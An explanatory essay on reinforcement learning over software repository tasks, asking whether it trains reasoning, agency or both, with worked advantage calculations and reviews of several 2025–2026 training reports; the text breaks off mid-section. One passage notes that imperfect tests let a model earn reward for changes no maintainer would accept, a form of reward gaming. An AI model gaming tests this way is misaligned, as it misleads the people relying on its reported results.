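# Reinforcement learning on software tasks: reasoning training, agency training, or both

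## What training on repository tasks involves

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored better. Developers of large language models use RL to improve both how a model thinks through a problem and how it carries out a long job with tools, though researchers usually describe these two uses separately.

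Training on software projects seems to develop both reasoning and agency. The developer gives the model a repository, the full set of files in a software project, along with a request to change something in it, and then usually runs tests to check whether the change works. A model cannot repair a large program without reasoning about code. In many set-ups it also has to open files, run commands, read the results and decide when the job is finished. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, presented an early version of this training as a way to improve reasoning, while Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists training on the same kind of problem under "agentic" RL.

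Whether repository training is labeled reasoning training or agency training matters because some people want one ability without the other. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system that would be highly intelligent but have few means of acting and no goals of its own. The website Keep the Future Human argues for "Tool AI" over systems that are at once highly intelligent, general and autonomous. A developer who wanted to advance reasoning while holding back long-horizon agency would need to know whether repository training develops reasoning, agency or both. The answer could also help explain why AI models complete increasingly long tasks. Researchers track this trend with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time.

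### Reasoning training and agency training

Reasoning training is RL on problems that the model answers in one response, thinking in text before it gives a final answer that a program or another model can check. A maths problem is the usual example. Take the question of how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model writes out its thinking, perhaps several pages of it, and ends with a number. A checking program compares the number with 400 and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Nobody grades the pages in between. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how RL methods share out credit for success, puts the length of such a response at about 500 tokens for easy school problems and at 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or part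 of a longer one.)

Agency training is RL on tasks in which the model acts over many turns, sees the results of its actions, and decides what to do next and when to stop. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a typical environment, built by Nvidia for financial questions, in which the model can search company filings, parse documents, retrieve evidence and then submit an answer with its sources. The model cannot do this in a single response because it doesn't know which filing to open until it has seen the search results. According to Zhang, tasks of this kind take from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reach a total of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

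*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares agentic RL with older training on human preferences. In preference training, an episode starts from one prompt and ends when the model responds, so the number of decision steps, T, is 1. In agentic RL, T is greater than 1, the model sees only part of the state of the world at each step, and its actions change that state. Reasoning training also has T = 1, however long the reasoning is.

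Reasoning tasks and agentic tasks can both involve writing code that is scored by tests. A competitive-programming problem asks for a self-contained program, which the scorer runs against test cases, but developers usually treat it as a reasoning problem because the model writes its solution in one go. Nvidia's training of Nemotron 3.5 Super shows how developers tend to separate the two. Starting from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model in mid-training), the company trained a "reasoning teacher" on science, mathematics and competitive coding, and an "agentic teacher" on terminal, software-engineering and search tasks. It left every single-step environment out of the agentic teacher's training but used the same family of RL algorithm for both. It then trained one model to match these two teachers and several others.

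### What a repository task contains

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work at the training-data company Surge AI, describe the format in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Their training set included 1,000 repository tasks, each pairing a snapshot of a real repository with a request for a specific, realistic change. The format comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers post on the code-hosting site GitHub.

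Two groups of tests grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour, so they fail on the original code and pass once the task author's solution is in place. Pass-to-pass tests check what already works, so they pass before and after a correct change. The model never sees the fail-to-pass tests. It can often see many of the pass-to-pass tests because they come partly from the repository's own test suite, though in about half the tasks the task author added hidden ones.

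One of their tasks listed 20 requirements for a feature in a web framework. The eighteenth was for a component with two methods, one to read some statistics and one to reset them. Before training, the model built nearly the whole feature but wrote these two methods as free-standing functions. It passed 121 of 137 target tests and failed the other 16 because they called the methods on the component, as the specification required.

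Tests are an imperfect measure of whether a change is correct. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) uses the term "weak feedback" for checks that run during the attempt and verify a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for success. The more closely the tests match the specification, the fewer opportunities a model has to earn reward for a change that no maintainer would accept.

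Preparing such tasks in bulk takes substantial engineering because each repository needs a working environment with the right language version and libraries. Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 code tasks. Its automated pipeline set up working environments for 70% of repository snapshots, across eight programming languages, and the company ran over 10,000 environments at once.

### One bug, two forms of training

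Suppose a ferry company keeps its bookings in a small program. A member of staff reports that an export of bookings from 3 March to 3 March comes out empty, and that an export for a whole week lacks the last day. The cause is a function in a file of date functions. It checks whether a day falls within a range, but counts the first day and leaves out the last. Two other files, one for plain-text exports and one for spreadsheets, call this function with the dates that the user typed. Another file, which draws up monthly invoices, calls it with 1 March and 1 April, so leaving out the last day is correct there.

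The quick fix is to make the date function count the last day. This fixes the exports, but a customer who sails on 1 April is then charged on both the March and April invoices. The correct fix leaves the function unchanged and extends the date range by one day in both export files. In this example, the task has four hidden fail-to-pass tests, which cover a one-day and a one-week export in each format, and one of the pass-to-pass tests checks the invoices at the turn of the month.

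In single-turn training, the prompt holds the complaint and the full text of the relevant files. The model thinks, up to a limit, and writes one answer that contains its edits, for instance as passages to find and their replacements. Software applies the edits and scores the result, and the model gets no chance to revise. Success depends on what the model can work out by reading. If the prompt includes the invoice file, the model may notice that the short repair would break it, but the model has no way to look up a file that was left out.

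Someone or something therefore has to choose the files beforehand. Wei and colleagues supplied the files that the developers had changed, plus some related but unchanged files. They added the unchanged files after finding that a model shown only changed files learned to edit every file it was given. In *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model chooses the files in an earlier single-turn step by predicting where the fault lies. Researchers call a fixed series of such steps (find the file, write the edit, write a test) a workflow or "agentless" method.

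Multi-turn training starts with little more than the complaint. The files sit in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The model reaches it through a harness, the software that passes along its commands and returns the results. In a good attempt, the model might search the project for the word "export" and open the two files it finds. It then writes a short script that asks for a one-day export, runs it and gets an empty file, which reproduces the bug. It follows the call to the date function, makes the short repair and reruns the script, which now works. Then it runs the project's existing tests, and the invoice test fails. The model opens the invoice file, finds the reason, undoes its edit, changes both export files, reruns everything and submits.

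A worse attempt could match this one until the script works, then submit without checking further. Both attempts would contain the same search and the same diagnosis of the date function. They would differ in the decision to keep checking, which a single-turn task never presents to the model as an action. Xiaomi's harness gives the model three tools, one to run commands, one to replace text and one called "finish", so the model has to choose when to stop.

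The multi-turn form takes far more resources to run. Nvidia allowed its agentic teacher up to two hours for each attempt. For an earlier model, it had moved software engineering into a separate stage because the attempts were so much slower and longer than those in other environments that they held up the shared training run (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026).

Developers can use both forms of training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained first on single-turn code repair and then on multi-turn work in live repositories. The table lists those two stages alongside the other runs.

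| Training run | What the model starts with | What it can do | What sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Issue and full files; 16,000-token window | Write one response | Textual similarity to the developers' own fix |
| Yang and colleagues, code-edit stage | Issue and full files; 64,000 tokens | Write one response | Tests, 0 or 1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, single-turn stage | Issue and selected code; about 98,000 tokens | Write one response | A second language model's judgement of the repair |
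| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, multi-turn stage | Issue and live repository; 256,000 tokens | Act for up to 200 turns | Compilation and tests |
| Mehta and colleagues, repository tasks | Request and live repository; about 262,000 tokens | Run commands until it stops | Share of target tests passed, or zero if anything that worked before now fails |

The scoring column includes two methods, the similarity score and the judge model, that let a single-turn run do without a working copy of the software. So when two runs get different results, the number of turns may be only one of several differences between them.

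### How a score becomes an update

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the ferry bug and two of them pass every test. Under pass/fail scoring the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The most common family of methods, which goes back to an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward R into an advantage A by comparing it with the other attempts at the same task:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

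The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. A passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had passed, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than it discourages each common failure.

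The update then goes through the attempt token by token. For each token that the model wrote, it computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that token more probable in that place, and multiplies the change by A. In symbols, an attempt contributes, up to a scaling factor and some safeguards against overly large steps,

A × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ)

where yₜ is a token the model wrote, cₜ is everything that came before it, π is the probability the model gives to that token, and the sum runs over all the tokens the model wrote. A positive A makes them all more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative A makes them all less likely.

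In multi-turn training, a single advantage, +1.73 or −0.58, multiplies everything the model produced over the whole attempt. *Self-Credit* (2026) states this rule explicitly for GRPO, where the advantage applies uniformly to every token of the thinking and the actions, including the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, separates the text the model wrote (its thoughts, tool calls and final answer) from the text the environment returned (tool results and retrieved passages). Developers "mask" the environment's text, which excludes it from the calculation, because otherwise the update would reinforce text the model didn't write. The masked text is still part of cₜ, so in the ferry example the model learns what to write after reading a failure message from the invoice test, but not how to produce the message itself.

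The calculation therefore treats reasoning and acting alike. The model's remark to itself that the function leaves out the last day and its command to run the test suite are both strings of tokens with the same multiplier. The mistaken short repair also gets +1.73 if the model later undid it and passed, while a good search for the word "export" gets −0.58 in an attempt that failed. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 leads to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions that follow. *TRACE* (2026) similarly notes that this kind of advantage can rank a successful attempt above failed ones but cannot distinguish useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within it. Repetition over many groups separates good moves from bad. Running the tests before submitting appears more often in attempts that pass, so its updates add up, while updates for irrelevant moves tend to cancel.

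If anything, the uniform rule puts most of its weight on thinking, because models write more of it. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that actions made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens models wrote in four multi-turn environments. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model's uncertainty over its action tokens correlated with how much the outcome varied between attempts (a correlation of 0.54), but its uncertainty over its reasoning tokens did not. Reducing the weight on reasoning tokens and increasing it on uncertain action tokens raised success rates throughout. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where a very small model's success rate rose from 16.2% to 81.4%.

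These models were small, with three billion parameters or fewer, and worked on three puzzles and a simulated shop. The thinking before an edit in a repository may affect the result more than thinking does in Sokoban. The experiment does show that a developer can weight thoughts and actions differently if the software marks where each begins and ends. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) use a second, learned function to estimate a separate advantage for each token, but they too usually give thoughts and actions equal weight.

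The same rule applies to single-turn training, where the one response gets the one number, but the model learns in different circumstances. In a single-turn run on the ferry bug, the model never sees a failed test or an empty search result, so it is never trained on what to write after one. A multi-turn run provides that training at nearly every turn.

### Why hard tasks give little signal

The advantage formula has a blind spot. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the update learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight pass. For a task on which each attempt passes independently with probability q, the chance of a silent group of eight is

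q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

Mehta and colleagues calculate that 43% of groups are silent at a pass rate of 10%. At 5%, the figure is 66%. Silent groups contribute nothing to training, even though every attempt in them runs to its end. More attempts per task make silent groups less common but take more compute. The table applies the same formula to other pass rates and to groups of 64, the size that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports for its multi-turn stage.

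| Pass rate per attempt | Silent groups, 8 attempts | Silent groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

Developers respond partly by choosing which tasks to train on. Yang and colleagues set aside every prompt that the model failed in all of 16 attempts, and brought them back once training had raised the success rate. For the multi-turn stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia removed the tasks that an intermediate version of the model always solved and a random 90% of those it never solved. Which tasks a model learns from therefore depends on which ones it can already sometimes solve. A collection of repositories may contain week-long projects, but under pass/fail scoring these contribute almost nothing to training until the model occasionally finishes one.

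Partial credit is another way to address the problem. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the share of fail-to-pass tests that an attempt satisfies, or to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. Suppose none of eight attempts at the ferry bug fully succeeds. Two repair the plain-text export but not the spreadsheet, so they pass 2 of the 4 target tests and get 0.5 each. One makes the short repair and passes all four target tests, but it breaks the invoices and gets 0. The other five pass no target tests and also get 0. Pass/fail scoring would give all eight attempts the same reward, so the group would provide no training signal. With partial credit, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the two half-finished attempts get advantages of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58.

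Those numbers are the same as before because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. The best attempts in a weak group are therefore reinforced as strongly as complete successes in other groups. The choice of reward also affects which habits are reinforced. Checking the invoices before submitting adds nothing to the reward if the scorer looks only at exports, but it can save the entire reward if the scorer gives zero for any regression. Two developers could run the same repository tasks in the same harness and still reward different amounts of care because they score attempts differently.

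### Three ways to classify the training

The update does not separate reasoning from acting, so any label must be based on some other criterion. People who disagree about repository training often apply different criteria, of which three are in use.

The simplest criterion is the form of the task. If the model answers once from a fixed prompt, the training is reasoning training, and if it acts, observes and decides when to stop, it is agency training. Xiaomi's report classes RL on single-turn tasks as non-agentic, and RL on interactive tasks that call for planning, action and adaptation to feedback as agentic. Anyone can apply this criterion before a run begins, which would make it attractive for a rule or a company policy. But the label for the ferry bug then depends on whether the developer pastes the files into the prompt or leaves them in a sandbox. The criterion also doesn't account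 for what the model does during an attempt. A model in a multi-turn harness might open four files, think for 20,000 tokens and submit a finished edit, which is close to what it would do in a single turn.

One can instead compare the model's attempts from before and after training to see which behaviour changed. If the trained model now works out from reading the code that invoices depend on the date function, its reasoning has improved. If it reads no better than before but now runs the full test suite before it submits, the training has changed how it conducts the work. Mehta and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same tasks in this way. The comparison is slow, and it calls for judgement because thinking through the cases that an edit might break and running a test that covers them can be the same habit of checking.

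The remaining criterion is transfer, which is improvement on kinds of tasks that were absent from training. Practice on repositories has taught something about reasoning if it raises mathematics scores, and something about agency if it raises scores on web search or on operating unfamiliar tools over many turns. This criterion is the most relevant to a developer who wants one ability without the other, but it requires benchmarks that measure the two separately. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) objects that agent benchmarks typically mix them, since better reasoning and greater agency both raise task-completion rates. Mathematics scores are therefore clearer evidence of reasoning than agent benchmark scores are of agency.

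The criteria can lead to different classifications of the same run. Xiaomi's code training is agency training by its form, since the model has a command line, an editing tool and a button to finish. It is harder to classify by transfer, because the company reports that it raised scores both on other agentic tasks and on mathematics and general reasoning.

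## The case that it is reasoning training

One answer is that a repository task is a hard problem with a checkable answer, like a competition maths problem, and that the model runs commands mainly to find out what the problem is. In the ferry example, searching the project for the word "export" takes little skill. The hard part is seeing that the invoices depend on the date function leaving out the last day. RL reinforces the attempts in which the model works this out. Over many tasks, this should strengthen general habits of thought, such as tracing a consequence through several files or doubting a first diagnosis. These habits are useful beyond software, so the model should also get better at mathematics.

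If reinforcement learning on software tasks is reasoning training, a model trained on repository problems without acting as an agent should improve on unrelated reasoning tests. It should also need little practice with tools to work well as an agent. Wei and colleagues at Meta examined the first prediction in February 2025. In September 2025, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI examined how easily a model trained on single-turn steps becomes an agent.

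### Training on edits alone

Wei and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model. They filtered GitHub's history down to about 11 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that maintainers had accepted, leaving out every repository that SWE-bench uses. From these they selected changes that fixed a reported bug. The model wrote each repair in a single response. A response in the wrong format received a reward of −1, and any other received a score from 0 to 1 for the repair's textual similarity to the developers' patch. Training ran for 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 820,000 attempts.

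Similarity is a crude measure of a repair. If the ferry company's developers had added a day to the range in each export file, a model that put the same correction into a small shared function would score lower, even though the program would behave the same way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. They also tried a stricter reward that gave 1 only for an exact match with the developers' patch. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much to match exactly.

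The model trained with the similarity reward solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked for quality. For each issue, the workflow generated 500 candidate patches and used tests to choose one. The model had trained only on writing edits, but it could also carry out the workflow's other steps, including finding the relevant files and writing tests to reproduce the bug.

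The researchers then tested the model on tasks outside its training. They compared it with the original Llama model and with a control they had trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example outputs. The control learned from worked solutions to the same kind of issue, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Original model | Fine-tuned control | RL model |
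|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, input | Works out what input gives a stated output | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, output | Works out what a short program returns | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | Solves competition maths problems | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | Solves the same problems | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval+ | Writes short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
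| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions | Writes code that uses software libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | Completes code that uses software libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU | Answers exam questions in many subjects | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that RL on real software problems alone can improve a model's general reasoning. They published excerpts in which the trained model questions its first assumption about a bug, considers several ways to write a function and breaks a geometry problem into parts. The researchers did not count how often the original model did the same, so the excerpts don't show how much the training added.

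### How much of the gain was reasoning

Most of the rise in the MATH score from 63.2 to 73.7 comes from formatting, which weakens what looks like the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond code. The strict marking required the result to follow the word "Answer:", and only the RL model did this consistently. When the researchers also accepted results in a box, as is usual in mathematical typesetting, the original model's score rose to 70.9 and the RL model's stayed at 73.7. The gain in solving problems was therefore about 2.8 points rather than 10.5. The fine-tuned control gained 0.8 points under the same lenient marking.

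The improvement in formatting makes sense, since a badly formatted response earned the lowest possible reward. It also appears on the repair task. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right files and allowed one attempt, the original model wrote a correctly formatted edit for 12.2% of issues and fixed 5.4% of them. The RL model wrote a correctly formatted edit for 95.6% and fixed 34.8%. Among correctly formatted edits alone, the original model succeeded about 44% of the time and the RL model about 36%. This comparison probably favors the original model, which may have managed the format mainly on easy issues. Even so, the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% is a poor measure of improved reasoning. The fine-tuned control is a fairer comparison because it formatted 96.2% of its edits correctly. It fixed 29.6% of the issues, so the RL model's lead of 5.2 points must come from something other than format.

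The gains on the other tests are uneven. Scores on BigCodeBench-Hard did not change, although the paper's abstract lists library use among the skills that improved. On HumanEval+, the model solved six more of the 164 problems. The largest improvement was on CRUXEval, which is a good test of reasoning because the model has to follow a program's logic without running it. But the fine-tuned control gained almost as much on predicting outputs, which suggests that much of this benefit came from studying repairs in any form. RL had a clear advantage over imitation in that it lowered none of these scores, while the control fell below the original model on both versions of BigCodeBench-Hard, on HumanEval+, on MMLU and on MATH under strict marking.

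*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar experiment on models that already reasoned well. Nvidia trained three models by RL on mathematics, then on competitive programming, and finally on single-turn repository repair. In the last stage, another language model judged how closely each repair matched the developers' own. The table gives the change in each score during the repository stage. The "unified" model can answer with or without thinking first, and the other two always think first.

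| Benchmark | 8-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter unified model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +5.2 | +5.6 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Training on repository repair had no measurable effect on mathematics or science. Nvidia attributes the small changes outside repair to ordinary variation between checkpoints and test runs. The earlier maths stage, however, had raised the three models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 0.1, 2.3 and 1.3 points, which is some evidence that reasoning practice helped with repair.

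The different starting points may explain why the Llama model gained a little in mathematics and Nvidia's models did not. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was an ordinary chat model, so repository training may have taught it to think at length, as RL on almost any checkable problem would have. Nvidia's models had already learned this from training on mathematics. The two experiments also differ in model size and reward, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, repository problems are one of several ways to teach a model to reason, and they add little once the model has learned to reason another way.

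The kind of reasoning also limits how far the benefit spreads. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. Gains carried over between mathematics and code, where solutions follow strict logical steps, but not from either to law, finance or medicine. They also compared 18 existing RL-trained models with their versions from before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields that the training covered and fell by 3.19% elsewhere.

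Transfer can be lopsided even between code and mathematics. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compares RL on code problems alone with RL on maths problems alone. Code training produced the best coding scores but transferred to mathematics and science much less than maths training did to other fields. Both studies used self-contained problems rather than repositories, so they are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that a developer should not expect training on software to improve a model's reasoning about everything.

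### From a fixed workflow to an agent

Wei and colleagues note that their method splits the job into separate steps, which keeps the model from learning through interaction. They planned to try agentic RL next. Their experiment therefore shows what a model learns from repository problems when it cannot act, but leaves open whether that learning is useful to an agent.

Yang and colleagues studied this question with Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model. They started with a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it further general training, called mid-training, on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on long reasoning by another model, DeepSeek R1, about which files to change and how. Finally, they applied the single-turn RL on code edits, training the model to write tests as well as fixes. They gave a test a reward of 1 if it failed on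 the faulty code and passed once the correct fix was in place, and 0 otherwise.

The model's responses grew longer as its scores rose during RL, which also happens in maths training. One response that the researchers printed resembles work on a maths problem. The model was fixing a function that inserts columns into a matrix. It proposed a correction, doubted it, and tried an example that a pupil could work through on paper, with six columns and two new ones inserted at position 3. The old columns 3, 4 and 5 had to move to positions 5, 6 and 7, so the code should have subtracted 2 from the new position to find the old one, but it subtracted 5.

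Within its workflow, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per issue, and 60.4% when it generated 40 of each and chose the patch that did best. The researchers then turned it into an agent through supervised fine-tuning, with no multi-turn RL. The training data was 5,016 trajectories, or full records of individual attempts, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on repository tasks over many turns. Given up to 100 turns, the agent solved 48.6% of the issues on a single attempt.

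To find out what the earlier training had contributed, Yang and colleagues did the same with four saved versions of the model: the base model, the mid-trained version, the version fine-tuned on reasoning, and the final RL version. They varied the number of agent trajectories from none to 5,016. The base model needed all 5,016, about 1.5 × 2²⁸ tokens, to reach its best single-attempt score. The RL version matched that score with 100 trajectories, about 2²³ tokens. The saving is

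(1.5 × 2²⁸) / 2²³ = 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48

so the RL version needed roughly one forty-eighth as much agent data, or 8.4 million tokens instead of 403 million. If working as an agent were mainly a matter of practice at acting, so few examples should not have been enough.

The versions also differed in how much they gained from longer sessions. After training all four on the full set of trajectories, the researchers tested them with different turn limits, allowing three attempts at each issue. The base model gained little beyond about 50 turns, the mid-trained version beyond about 60, and the version fine-tuned on reasoning beyond about 70. The RL version kept improving past 70. Yang and colleagues suggest that the habit of reconsidering work, learned through long single-turn reasoning, carries over to long sequences of actions.

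They then looked at where in a session the extra successes came from. They used a second model's labels for each turn to find the point where the agent had finished its first repair but had not yet rerun the tests. They counted how many attempts would have succeeded if the agent had submitted at that point, and how many more succeeded by the end. The counts cover three runs on each of 500 issues, or 1,500 attempts.

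| Successful attempts | Base version | RL version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first repair | 484 | 605 | +121 |
| Added by the end of the session | 94 | 113 | +19 |
| Total | 578 | 718 | +140 |

About 86% of the RL version's advantage was already present at the first repair. This fits the view that single-turn training mainly improves the model's ability to work out what is wrong with the code. By then, though, the agent had usually explored the repository and written a script to reproduce the error, so some of the 121 extra successes may reflect better exploration.

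The RL version also did somewhat better after the first repair. It fixed 113 of the 895 attempts that were still failing, about 13%, compared with 94 of 1,016, or about 9%, for the base version. Yang and colleagues call this a coarse measure of reflection because the agent also writes new tests in this part of the session, a skill their RL had trained directly.

### The agent data in Kimi-Dev's training

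The comparison between the base model and the RL version has a serious weakness because Kimi-Dev had trained on a lot of agent data before it reached the 100 trajectories. Its mid-training included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions, repeated four times. These sessions therefore made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens, roughly 100 times as much as the full set of Claude trajectories.

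In these sessions, the model used tools to search a project, open files, edit them and stop, but it could not run code. The researchers built part of the data from human developers' records, treating each note about a change as the agent's reasoning and each change as its action. In some sessions, they had the agent open a file unrelated to the bug, then added a remark that the file needed no change. The RL version had therefore practised several habits that one would want to attribute to its reasoning training.

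A fairer test compares the RL version with the mid-trained version, since both were trained on the simulated sessions. The mid-trained version scored well below the RL version with no agent trajectories or only a single training step on them, but it had roughly caught up with 200 trajectories. By this measure, the later reasoning stages saved the model a few hundred trajectories at most. The RL version still scored highest in nearly every setting and made better use of long sessions, so the later stages probably also had some lasting benefit.

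Before any adaptation, however, the RL version did worse as an agent than the version fine-tuned on reasoning, which had gone through every stage except RL. Yang and colleagues think RL had tied the model too closely to the workflow's input and output format. A small amount of agent data was enough to undo this. The fine-tuned version's performance dropped sharply when it learned from 200 trajectories, perhaps because it memorised them. The RL version's performance did not, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned more transferable skills.

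The 48-fold saving also applies only to agent trajectories, and the figure would be different if it counted all the computing involved. Mid-training alone used more than 370 times as many tokens as the full set of agent trajectories. A developer might still find this worthwhile, because single-turn material from GitHub is much easier to collect than agent sessions in working environments.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes a more direct test, in which Nvidia measured the same model as an agent before and after single-turn repair training, with no adaptation in between. Its score inside a workflow rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and its score as an agent rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. Nvidia concludes that better code repair carries over to agent work, in line with Kimi-Dev. The agent gain could be chance, since it amounts to only 20 more successes in 2,000 attempts. The model had also already trained on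 125,000 agent samples, which may have left little for single-turn training to add. Nvidia found a gain of the same size at an earlier stage of training, where adding workflow examples to the agent examples used for fine-tuning raised the agent score from 48.9% to 49.9%.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to imitate the same agent trajectories as Kimi-Dev, on writing individual methods for the Django web framework. The fine-tuned model beat the original when both worked inside an agent harness, but had no advantage when both answered directly. The fine-tuned model scored 66.6 without the harness, 39.6 with a harness limited to ten steps and 63.5 with one that allowed 75. Imitating an agent seems to have taught the model how to work in the harness without making it a better programmer. This supports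 the idea that Kimi-Dev's skill at repair came from its earlier training, although imitation may teach different things from RL on the same tasks.

### Whether multi-turn training raises maths scores

All the training gains described so far came from single-turn RL or imitation. The claim that repository training is reasoning training must also hold for multi-turn RL, because the dispute is about how to classify multi-turn RL. If the improvement is in the model's thinking, practice at reading files, running tests and revising code should also raise its scores in mathematics and science.

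In its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, Xiaomi reports that multi-turn RL in about 120,000 software environments improved a supervised fine-tuned model's mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi concludes that agentic training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". This is the most direct support from 2026 for the reasoning view, and the training run was much larger than those for SWE-RL or Kimi-Dev.

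The size of the effect is hard to tell because Xiaomi only charts the gains outside software, without giving scores in the text, and describes no control run with the same amount of training on other problems. Some of the gain in mathematics could therefore be the kind of formatting improvement that inflated the MATH score in Meta's experiment.

Another part of the report suggests that the benefit for science was limited. Xiaomi trained several specialist models by RL, then used the best model in each area to teach a final model. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, the best teacher was an RL specialist that scored 93.9, compared with 89.3 for the student model before this teaching. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the best teacher was that same student model, at 84.9. If training on software had greatly improved scientific reasoning, the software specialist would probably have been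 the better teacher, assuming Xiaomi considered it.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published maths or science scores, compared with a control, for a model trained by multi-turn RL on repositories alone. Mehta and colleagues, for example, tested their repository-trained model only on six agentic coding benchmarks.

Two studies from 2026 come close, but their results differ. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports on two 8-billion-parameter models trained with ordinary RL on 8,000 repository tasks. This training helped little on long-text tests outside coding, and sometimes made the models worse. They did better when 1,000 of the tasks were replaced with pairs of contrasting trajectories, with a separate training objective for telling them apart. These tests don't measure mathematical ability, but a general improvement in thinking should have helped with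 them.

The other study, *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, instead of software. Imitating successful attempts lowered a model's score on GPQA-Diamond from about 51.5% to 44.6%. RL with an added objective for critical reasoning raised it to 53.4% and also gave the best result on a set of 500 maths problems. On one hard science question, the trained model checked its answer by substituting it back into the original equations, although its training had included no science.

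This last result makes it harder to classify training by its effect on maths and science scores. The model became slightly better at science by practising multi-turn household tasks, which are agency training in form. Likewise, a rise in maths scores after repository training would show that the model's reasoning had improved, but not whether it had also become better at acting.

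## The case that it is agency training

Strong models working on repository tasks often build most of what the request asks for and then stop too early, with one requirement missing or an old feature broken. The argument for agency training is that these models mostly have the knowledge they need, and that training teaches them to keep working until they have finished the task and verified the result.

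In the ferry example, a model that makes the short repair and submits it could probably explain the invoice problem once it saw the failed test. Its mistake was to submit before running the tests, and RL can teach it to run them first even if its understanding of dates and invoices doesn't improve.

The main evidence comes from two studies by Surge AI. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues trained a coding model on software tasks and compared how it worked before and after. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, August 2026) reports training a general model on office tasks and then measuring its performance on repositories. If success on repositories depends largely on how a model conducts a long job, practice at other long jobs should help.

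### One pass over 1,700 tasks

Mehta and colleagues started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's product page, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, describes the model as built for long-horizon coding, so it already had some ability as an agent. Besides the 1,000 repository tasks, the training set had 700 terminal tasks, in which the model works at a command line to produce a specified output, which a hidden program then checks.

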